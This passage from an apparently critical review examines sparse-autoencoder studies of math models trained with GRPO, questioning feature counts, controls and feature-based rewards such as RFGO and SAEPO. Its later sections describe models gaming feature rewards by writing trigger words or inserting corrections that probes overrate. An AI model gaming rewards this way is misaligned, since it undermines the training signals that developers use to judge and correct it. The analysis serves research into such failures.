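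Under this rule, 5 features were unique to easy problems, 4 to medium and 35 to hard. The team takes this to mean that hard problems activate reasoning features that easier problems do not, and can create new features. But the run on hard problems, in which those 35 features grew, raised the average benchmark score by only one point.

The appendix also weakens the contrast. To interpret the features, the team used the logit lens to see which words each one promotes. Among those unique to hard problems, the paper describes five:

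| Feature | Words promoted | Team's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 2665 | "implies", "conclude", "necessarily" | Logical deduction |
| 450 | "denote", "assume" | Introducing a hypothesis |
| 4657 | "achievable", "constructions" | Showing that something can be built |
| 22590 | "strengthening" | Strengthening a condition |
| 4456 | "maximize" | Optimisation |

The others promote rare words, and the team calls them "most likely statistical artifacts", which leaves five of the 35. By the same reading, the easy subset has one clear feature (24572, which promotes "Lemma" and "claim"), and the medium subset has one that promotes "forth" and "us", plus an artefact of Chinese question templates. Counting only the clear features gives five for the hard subset and one for each of the others, a much less striking difference than 35 against 5 and 4.

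### Universal and "emerging" features

The team calls features universal if they grew on every training set. It reports many such features, covering basic operations such as defining variables, linking causes and marking conclusions, but does not give their number. The table cited as evidence duplicates the one that compares the temporal and ordinary SAEs by token, with the same caption and figures, and describes all 24,576 features. Readers of the May 2026 version therefore cannot check which features are universal.

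The universal features grew fastest on easy problems and slowest on hard ones. GRPO gives every rollout an advantage of zero when all the rollouts for a problem succeed, so the model could learn from easy problems only because it still sometimes failed on them. This contradicts the team's explanation that easy problems provide consistent positive feedback.

Another 13 features had ReasonScores near zero at the start of training and clearly positive by the end. One fires on the phrase that introduces the final answer, another on headings such as "Identify the condition", a third on "we can write" and a fourth on action words such as "test" and "using". The team concludes that RLVR built these behaviours from scratch. If that is right, it is direct evidence against the view that RLVR only amplifies what the base model can already do.

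A feature can still be active when its ReasonScore is zero. For example, a feature with a 0.0010 share of the activity near reasoning words, an entropy factor of 0.8 and a 0.0008 share of the activity elsewhere scores exactly zero. The earliest saved model had also been trained for two steps, so the comparison leaves out the base model. Because the dictionary came from the final model, its features describe that model best. Some of them would therefore appear to grow towards the end of training even if the same information had been present all along in a slightly different direction.

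### Whether the groups are really separate

The paper does not specify whether the team measured features on the same text for all models or on each model's own output. In the second case, a feature's score can rise just because the model's wording has changed. Suppose a feature has a strength of 2.0 at "therefore" and zero at the other reasoning words. If "therefore" makes up 10% of the reasoning words, the feature's average strength near such words is 0.2. If training raises that share to 30%, the average rises to 0.6, although the feature responds to every word as before.

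This is a real danger here because training changed the models' writing so much. Training on easy problems shortened the responses and training on hard ones lengthened them, except where the model stopped writing solutions. In the one-problem runs, the features that grew most on hard problems respond to connecting words and to "is", and the team links these features to longer responses.

Chance might also explain the counts. Suppose each feature's score followed a random walk during training, independently in each run. Its correlation with time would exceed 0.55 about 30% of the time and stay below 0.30 about 60% of the time. The top 0.5% of 24,576 features is 123 features, and nearly all of them would have a high correlation in the run where they gained so much. About 36% of them (0.6 × 0.6) would stay below 0.30 in both other runs, so around 40 features per difficulty would pass as unique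 by chance. The counts of 5 and 4 are far lower, so the actual scores must move together across runs more than independent random walks would. But hard problems give GRPO the fewest and noisiest updates, so that run may still have drifted in its own direction, and one run per difficulty isn't enough to tell whether it did.

The frozen dictionary could add to the problem because it suits the full-data model and is likely to fit other models worse the further they move from that one. An autoencoder that receives unfamiliar activations may switch on many features at once that rarely fire otherwise. This would look like a large, synchronised group of new features that promote rare words, which is close to what the team found after training on hard problems. Comparing the reconstruction error across the runs would show whether this happened. The dictionary can also miss any direction that only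 the model trained on hard problems developed, so the count could be too high or too low.

The paper's interpretations of these features also conflict. Its main text says that hard problems reinforce superficial patterns such as "discourse glue" and weaken features for reasoning, while its appendix associates hard problems with features for advanced proofs. The two accounts are based on different selections of features. The paper also counts features for conclusion connectives as reasoning when medium problems strengthen them, but calls feature 24299, which fires on "Therefore" and "so", filler when hard problems strengthen it. The labels seem to depend on the benchmark scores, so they can't be used to explain those scores.

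Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes to predict how hard people find a problem from a model's activations. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the same base model as in the feature analysis, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.82 with human difficulty on AMC problems. Lugoloobi and Russell repeated this at every step of a GRPO run and removed the overall trend with training time before comparing the probe's performance with the model's accuracy. Steps where the probe worked better than expected from the trend also tended to have higher accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with the training step, because almost anything that drifts during training will correlate with the step.

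Lugoloobi and Russell also steered the untrained model along the difficulty direction. Pushing it towards "easy" raised accuracy on MATH-500 and shortened the output, and strong pushes towards "hard" lowered accuracy. They do not compare this with random directions, and in their example the unsteered model repeated a single word until it reached the length limit, so some of the benefit may come from breaking such loops. They also followed only one training run of this model. Even so, they tested whether the direction affects the output, which the difficulty study did not do for any of its features. (The difficulty study did use feature activity to guide further training, which the next section covers.)

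### An experiment that could separate them

A better experiment would label difficulty using 64 attempts per problem, which would distinguish a success rate of 5% from one of 30%, and would remove problems with wrong reference answers or ambiguous formats. Each difficulty level should contain the same number of problems. The runs should also receive similar numbers of groups of attempts with mixed results, since otherwise a difference between hard and medium problems may only reflect different amounts of effective training.

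Each difficulty needs several training runs, perhaps five. All the resulting models, and the base model, should read the same fixed set of solutions. The dictionary should come from activations pooled across all of them, and the analysis should be repeated with a second dictionary. The growth of feature f in run s on difficulty r can then be written as

$$\Delta_{f,r,s} = u_f + d_{f,r} + \varepsilon_{f,r,s}$$

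where u is the growth common to all difficulties, d is the extra growth on one of them, and ε is the variation between runs. A universal feature has a large u and small values of d. A difficulty-specific one has a value of d that stands out from the variation between runs.

The made-up feature from the earlier table gained 0.0030 on hard problems and 0.0014 on medium ones. Suppose these are averages over five runs each. If the gains vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.0010, the difference is about 2.5 standard errors, and more than a hundred of 24,576 features would show a difference that large by chance. If the standard deviation is 0.0002, the difference is over 12 standard errors and almost certainly real, but the difficulty study's rule treats the two cases the same way.

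The experiment should also include two sets of medium problems chosen at random, with five runs on each. The sets don't differ in difficulty, so any feature that appears specific to one of them is a false positive. Finding 35 features specific to hard problems would mean little if the same rule finds 30 false positives here, but would deserve attention if it finds only two.

Only then is it worth testing what the features do. The researchers would remove all the hard-specific features together, and compare this with removing equally large groups of random features that fire as often and as strongly, the kind of control that *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* used for in-context learning. They should do this in the model trained on hard problems and in the one trained on medium problems. The test problems must be ones that both models solve about half the time, because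 a model that already fails nearly everything has no accuracy to lose. The results might look like this, in percentage points of accuracy lost:

| Features removed | Model trained on hard problems | Model trained on medium problems |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-specific | 9 | 2 |
| Matched random | 3 | 2 |

The specific effect is (9 − 3) − (2 − 2) = 6 points. That would show that training on hard problems made the model rely on these features, beyond the general damage that any ablation causes. Removing universal features should lower both models' scores more than removing random ones. If the hard-specific features are only filler, removing them should lower scores no more than removing the random groups. The difficulty study already involved about 60 training runs, counting those on single problems, so a team of that size could manage 25 runs of the smaller model.

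## Feature activations as a training signal

Steering and ablation change features after training. Several groups have instead rewarded features during training and checked whether the model then solved more problems. An improvement does not prove that the features take part in reasoning. A reward only makes some texts more probable than others, so it can help whenever the feature tends to be stronger in better solutions. For example, if a model often omits the required box around its answer, rewarding a feature that fires on boxed answers would raise its score, even though the feature has nothing to do with solving the problem.

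### The difficulty study's feature reward

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tests its reasoning features with Reasoning Feature-Guided Optimization (RFGO). This method uses the study's frozen temporal SAE to adjust how strongly GRPO updates each token and to supply a reward when the checker's reward is uninformative.

To adjust the updates, RFGO splits a solution into sentences. For each sentence k it compares the average strengths of the reasoning features in the current model with those in a reference copy:

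$$D_k = \big\lVert \bar z_k^{\,\mathrm{model}} - \bar z_k^{\,\mathrm{ref}} \big\rVert_1$$

It then subtracts the average over the solution, which gives D̃_k, and multiplies the update for every token in sentence k by

$$w_k = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\exp\Big(\beta \sum_{r \ge k} \gamma^{\,r-k}\,\tilde D_r\Big),\; 0.8,\; 1.2\Big)$$

where β sets the strength of the effect and γ discounts later sentences. Suppose three sentences have differences of 1, 2 and 6, so that D̃ is −2, −1 and 3. With γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, their weights are 0.84, 1.05 and 1.20 (cut from 1.35). The checker's reward still determines whether a token becomes more or less probable. Because D_k ignores signs, a sentence where the reasoning features weakened counts as much as one where they strengthened by the same amount. The weights therefore cannot show that stronger reasoning features help.

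The feature-based reward is a more direct test. It applies only when the checker gives all the rollouts for a problem the same reward, which normally gives GRPO no training signal. RFGO then scores each rollout by the average strength of its reasoning features, weighted by ReasonScore.

Putting these scores through the usual GRPO formula turns tiny differences into large advantages, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are wrong, and seven have a feature score of 0.50 while one has 0.51. The last one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct solution among eight would get, even though its higher score may only reflect a few more words like "therefore". The paper acknowledges that the features are only a proxy and could reward text that just looks like reasoning. For this reason it keeps the checker's reward wherever that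 reward distinguishes between rollouts, but nothing corrects the proxy in the remaining groups.

The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The last column converts the difference between RFGO and full-data training into numbers of problems.

| Benchmark | Full data | Hard problems | Hard problems, rewritten | RFGO | RFGO against full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 40.96 | 39.76 | 43.37 | 44.56 | +3 |
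| AIME 2024 | 10.00 | 3.33 | 13.33 | 16.67 | +2 |
| MATH-500 | 72.20 | 65.00 | 68.40 | 72.00 | −1 |
| Minerva | 25.37 | 15.81 | 26.47 | 25.00 | −1 |
| OlympiadBench | 34.82 | 30.65 | 32.74 | 33.78 | −7 |
| Average | 36.67 | 30.91 | 36.86 | 38.40 | |

RFGO's average score is 1.73 points higher than full-data training's, but 1.33 of those points come from two more correct answers on the 30 AIME problems. Two problems matter this much because the average weights every benchmark equally, regardless of size. Across all benchmarks combined, RFGO solved about four fewer problems than full-data training.

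The apparent 7.5-point gain over training on hard problems is not reliable either, because the "hard" row matches the untrained model's scores. RFGO's lead over ordinary GRPO on medium problems (38.08) is only 0.32 points, about half of what one AIME problem adds to the score. The paper does not make clear which problems RFGO trained on. It also does not test the weights and the reward separately, or repeat the training with random features. These results provide no evidence that the features matter.

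The rewritten problems in the table give the original answer and ask for a value that the original problem supplied. In one hard problem, a and b are the roots of x² − mx + 2 = 0, and a + 1/b and b + 1/a are the roots of x² − px + q = 0. The task is to find q, which is 9/2. The rewritten version replaces the 2 with an unknown z, gives q as 9/2 and asks for z. Training on such problems worked much better than training on the originals, probably because the model could sometimes solve them, so its GRPO groups contained both correct and incorrect answers. However, the comparison does not test the role of any feature. The rewriting can also introduce errors. In this example, q = z + 2 + 1/z, so z could be 2 or 1/2, but the reference answer is only 2.

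### Comparing right and wrong solutions token by token

Better-controlled evidence comes from Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, who do not decide in advance which features represent reasoning. For each token t in a rollout, they compare the active SAE features with those at every token of another solution h to the same problem. They summarise the comparison as one similarity m_t⁽ʰ⁾, in which the closest matches count most. The token's score is

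$$S_t = \rho\,\Big(\operatorname*{mean}_{h\ \mathrm{correct}} m_t^{(h)} - \operatorname*{mean}_{h\ \mathrm{wrong}} m_t^{(h)}\Big)$$

The factor ρ is 1 when half the rollouts are correct and falls as the split becomes less even, for example to 0.25 when one rollout in eight is correct. The method standardises the scores and adds them to the usual advantage with a fixed weight. This can increase the credit given to a promising step in a wrong solution or reduce the credit given to an empty phrase in a correct one.

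Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three base models, each with GRPO and with a related algorithm, GSPO. In all six comparisons, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose, by 1.4 to 6.6 points, and so did accuracy on programming problems. Such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance. The largest gain is probably inflated, because GRPO alone did unusually badly on that model, scoring 35.3% compared with 41.7% for GSPO alone.

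On the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, they also varied the signal that they added to GRPO:

| Added signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 35.56% |
| Similarity of raw activations | 36.53% |
| Similarity of SAE features | 38.68% |
| Similarity of SAE features, sign reversed | 25.48% |

Reversing the sign badly hurt performance, so the scores carry information about what makes a solution succeed. It is less clear that the method works because of the SAE's features. They outperform raw activations by 2.15 points, and nearly all of that lead comes from seven AMC problems and one AIME problem. A comparison with an SAE that has random directions would also be useful.

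An informal experiment posted online in 2026 also compared SAE features with raw activations, this time as part of the reward. It trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on grade-school problems from GSM8K and tested it on 100 others. The model scored 74% with a reward for correct answers only and 76% when a reward for selected SAE features was added. Replacing those features with a raw direction that also correlated with correctness gave about 65%. If the test samples were independent, the standard error of the 11-point difference would be

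$$\sqrt{\frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{100} + \frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{100}} \approx 0.064$$

or 6.4 points, and the 95% interval would run from about −1.5 to 23.5. The models answered the same questions, so the true error depends on how often only one of the two was right. If that happened on 25 questions, the standard error would be 4.9 points, and if it happened on 45, it would be 6.6. The difference is therefore suggestive at best. Each reward also had only one training run, and the raw direction came from a different layer. The 2-point advantage over the ordinary reward is well within the error.

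Zhao and colleagues found that their method gave the most credit to features for words like "spherical" and "volume" in geometry, and to a feature for "calculate" in algebra. It gave the least to features for "if", "so", "but" and punctuation. RFGO does nearly the opposite, since ReasonScore favours features that activate around the connecting words in reasoning text. Both methods reportedly achieve higher average scores than ordinary GRPO, so a higher score is evidently a poor way to identify which features are responsible for the reasoning.

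Zhao and colleagues ran a more informative test, in which a larger model, Qwen3-32B, edited a single step of each solution and left the rest unchanged. It introduced an error in 304 solutions, for example by changing 8 × 3 = 24 to 8 × 3 = 25, and corrected one in 120. The errors lowered the score of the edited tokens by 0.58 standard deviations on average, and the corrections raised it by 0.16. When the model continued from the edited step, introducing an error reduced its success rate from 74% to 17%, and correcting one raised it from 15% to 32%.

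This is good evidence that the score responds to whether a step is right. Some of the drop after an error could still come from the edit, since an altered token may look unusual even when it is correct. The same averages of −0.58 and +0.16 would result if every edit lowered the score by 0.21 and correctness shifted it by 0.37 in either direction. Edits that don't affect correctness, such as swapping the 8 and the 3, would show how large this effect is.

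### Solutions that earn rewards are also more complete

Comparing solutions to the same problem, as Zhao and colleagues do, has a large advantage over pooling all rewarded solutions. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) show a problem that pooling can cause in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They filtered repetitive text and refusals out of a public collection of GRPO rollouts, selected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions, and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these solutions. The reward affected only the choice of texts, and the SAE's training objective was standard.

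They measured how well the features separate the two groups with the silhouette. For each solution it compares the mean distance a to its own group with the mean distance b to the other:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A value near 1 means clean separation, and a value near 0 means the groups overlap. With all the features, the average was 0.005. When the team kept only the features that individually separated the groups and projected them onto a map, the average rose to 0.79. Because the team chose these features for their ability to separate the same solutions, the increase does not by itself show that they discovered features for good reasoning.

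The team then looked for simpler differences between the groups. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of high-reward solutions and 69% of low-reward ones. All of the high-reward solutions had finished their reasoning section, compared with 83% of the low-reward ones. The median length was 1,211 words for high-reward solutions and 453 for low-reward ones. A classifier that used only these three properties reached an AUC of 0.70. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random high-reward solution above a random low-reward one, so guessing would score 0.5. A classifier that counted words and phrases reached 0.75 on new texts. An existing SAE trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups, with a silhouette score of 0.01.

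Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether a solution is complete. Completeness probably explains part of the separation, but their controls suggest it doesn't explain all of it. After they removed digits and words related to answers or structure, the word-based classifier still reached 0.83 in cross-validation, well above the 0.70 from completeness and length. The remaining difference could come from topic, because the selection did not pair high- and low-reward solutions to the same problem, and some kinds of problems may be easier.

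Little remains that could be called a reasoning feature. The team describes two of the selected features. One fires on mathematical symbols, and the other fires on words like "think", "formula" and "must" and on some common function words. Average activation strengths differed by only about 0.1 between the groups, and the team did not test whether the features affect the model's output. A simple next step would be to repeat the analysis using only complete solutions, matched by problem. There should be several hundred complete solutions in each group.

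Features whose strength tracks the reward during training have a similar problem. Du and colleagues found that a feature that fires on paragraph breaks had a correlation of 0.93 with the reward over a GRPO run. Others with correlations of 0.88 fire on newlines and section markers. Training a model to activate features chosen by this measure would mostly reward it for its layout.

### Training through a frozen autoencoder

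An SAE can also guide training without a reward. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Resa*, first train an SAE on a source model's activations as it reads questions with their answers but no worked solutions. They then freeze the SAE and insert it into a target model, usually DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, so that later layers receive the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activation. Small trainable adapters in the target model learn to minimise

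$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{with SAE}}\,\big\|\,p_{\text{without SAE}}\big)$$

the difference between the next-token probabilities with and without the SAE. After training, the team removes the SAE and keeps the adapters. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks after training on a dataset called STILL.

| Training of the distilled model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 41.18% |
| Ordinary SFT on the same questions and answers | 39.00% |
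| Through an SAE trained on general text | 44.99% |
| Through a new SAE, trained on a version of the model after reinforcement learning | 47.36% |
| Through a new SAE, trained on the distilled model itself | 48.06% |
| Reinforcement learning | 48.16% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the SAE extracts reasoning abilities and that training transfers them to the target model. But the training objective does not reward correct answers. The SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so inserting it disturbs the model, and the adapters learn to compensate. It is not obvious why this should improve reasoning once the SAE is removed. The features learned from reinforcement learning do not seem to be the reason, because an SAE from the distilled model worked just as well.

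The paper's ablations don't include a random SAE, the control that would show whether the learned features matter. A random SAE would disturb the model much more than a trained one, so a fair comparison would also include noise of the same size as the trained SAE's reconstruction error. If training with this noise also produced the gain, the gain would come from training under disturbance rather than from any features.

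Part of the gain comes from choosing the best checkpoint. On another dataset, DeepScaleR, the team evaluated ten checkpoints of one run. Their averages ranged from 40.87% to 48.95%, with a mean of 44.6%, and the paper's main comparison uses the highest. The mean is still above the starting model's 41.18%, so there may be a real improvement, but it is about half as large as the reported one.

Wang and colleagues also counted "reasoning features" in each layer of the source model, defined as those that fire on both markers around the reasoning section and nowhere else in the prompt. They then trained a model through each of 26 layers. The best accuracy, 49.42%, came from a layer with no such features, while the layer with the most, five, gave 47.66%. Across all 26 layers, the correlation between the count and accuracy is about −0.2. The team sees a better match between the distributions of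 counts and accuracies over the layers, because three clusters fitted to each fall in similar places. But both distributions are nearly flat, so the clusters would spread out evenly in each anyway.

### When rewarding a feature helps

Zhao and colleagues' mathematical analysis shows what a feature reward needs to do in order to work. Let s be the text written so far, P(s) the model's chance of reaching a correct answer from there, and f(s) the expected feature score. For each problem, one can write

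$$f(s) = c\,P(s) + b + e(s)$$

where c is a positive constant, b is another constant and e(s) is whatever part of the score the chance of success does not explain. Leaving aside clipping and the drift penalty, the feature term pushes the weights in the direction

$$\alpha\,(g + R)$$

Here α is the weight of the feature signal, g is the direction that raises the success rate (weighting some problems more than others), and R comes entirely from e. If R is smaller than g, a small enough step improves the model. If R is larger, training can raise the feature score while lowering the success rate.

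A feature can satisfy the condition even if the model doesn't use it, as when the feature merely registers a boxed answer. A feature that the model relies on may also fail to satisfy it. For instance, a model might use a feature to decide when to recheck its work, but rewarding that feature could teach it to recheck forever. The success or failure of a feature reward is therefore only weak evidence about whether the model uses the feature.

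Even a reward that works at first may stop working as the model learns to exploit it. GRPO changes the probabilities of tokens, so the easiest way to increase a feature's activation is usually to write words that trigger it. Ma and colleagues' injection test showed that a few words can be enough. Training also changes the model's activations, so the same text may receive a different score later.

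*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second problem by reading the reward from a frozen copy of the original model. Its probes estimate whether the trained model has properly withdrawn or corrected a false claim. The complete system reduced hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B by 58%, but only 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer false claims. Most of the rest came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it. A frozen copy keeps the measurement constant, but a model can still learn to write text that the probes rate too highly.

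To test whether particular features make a useful reward, researchers could compare them with random features that fire as often and as strongly, and with a reward that counts the words on which the chosen features fire. Each reward would need several training runs. If the chosen features beat both alternatives, their activity contains information about good solutions that the wording alone does not. Showing that the model relies on those features would still require an ablation.
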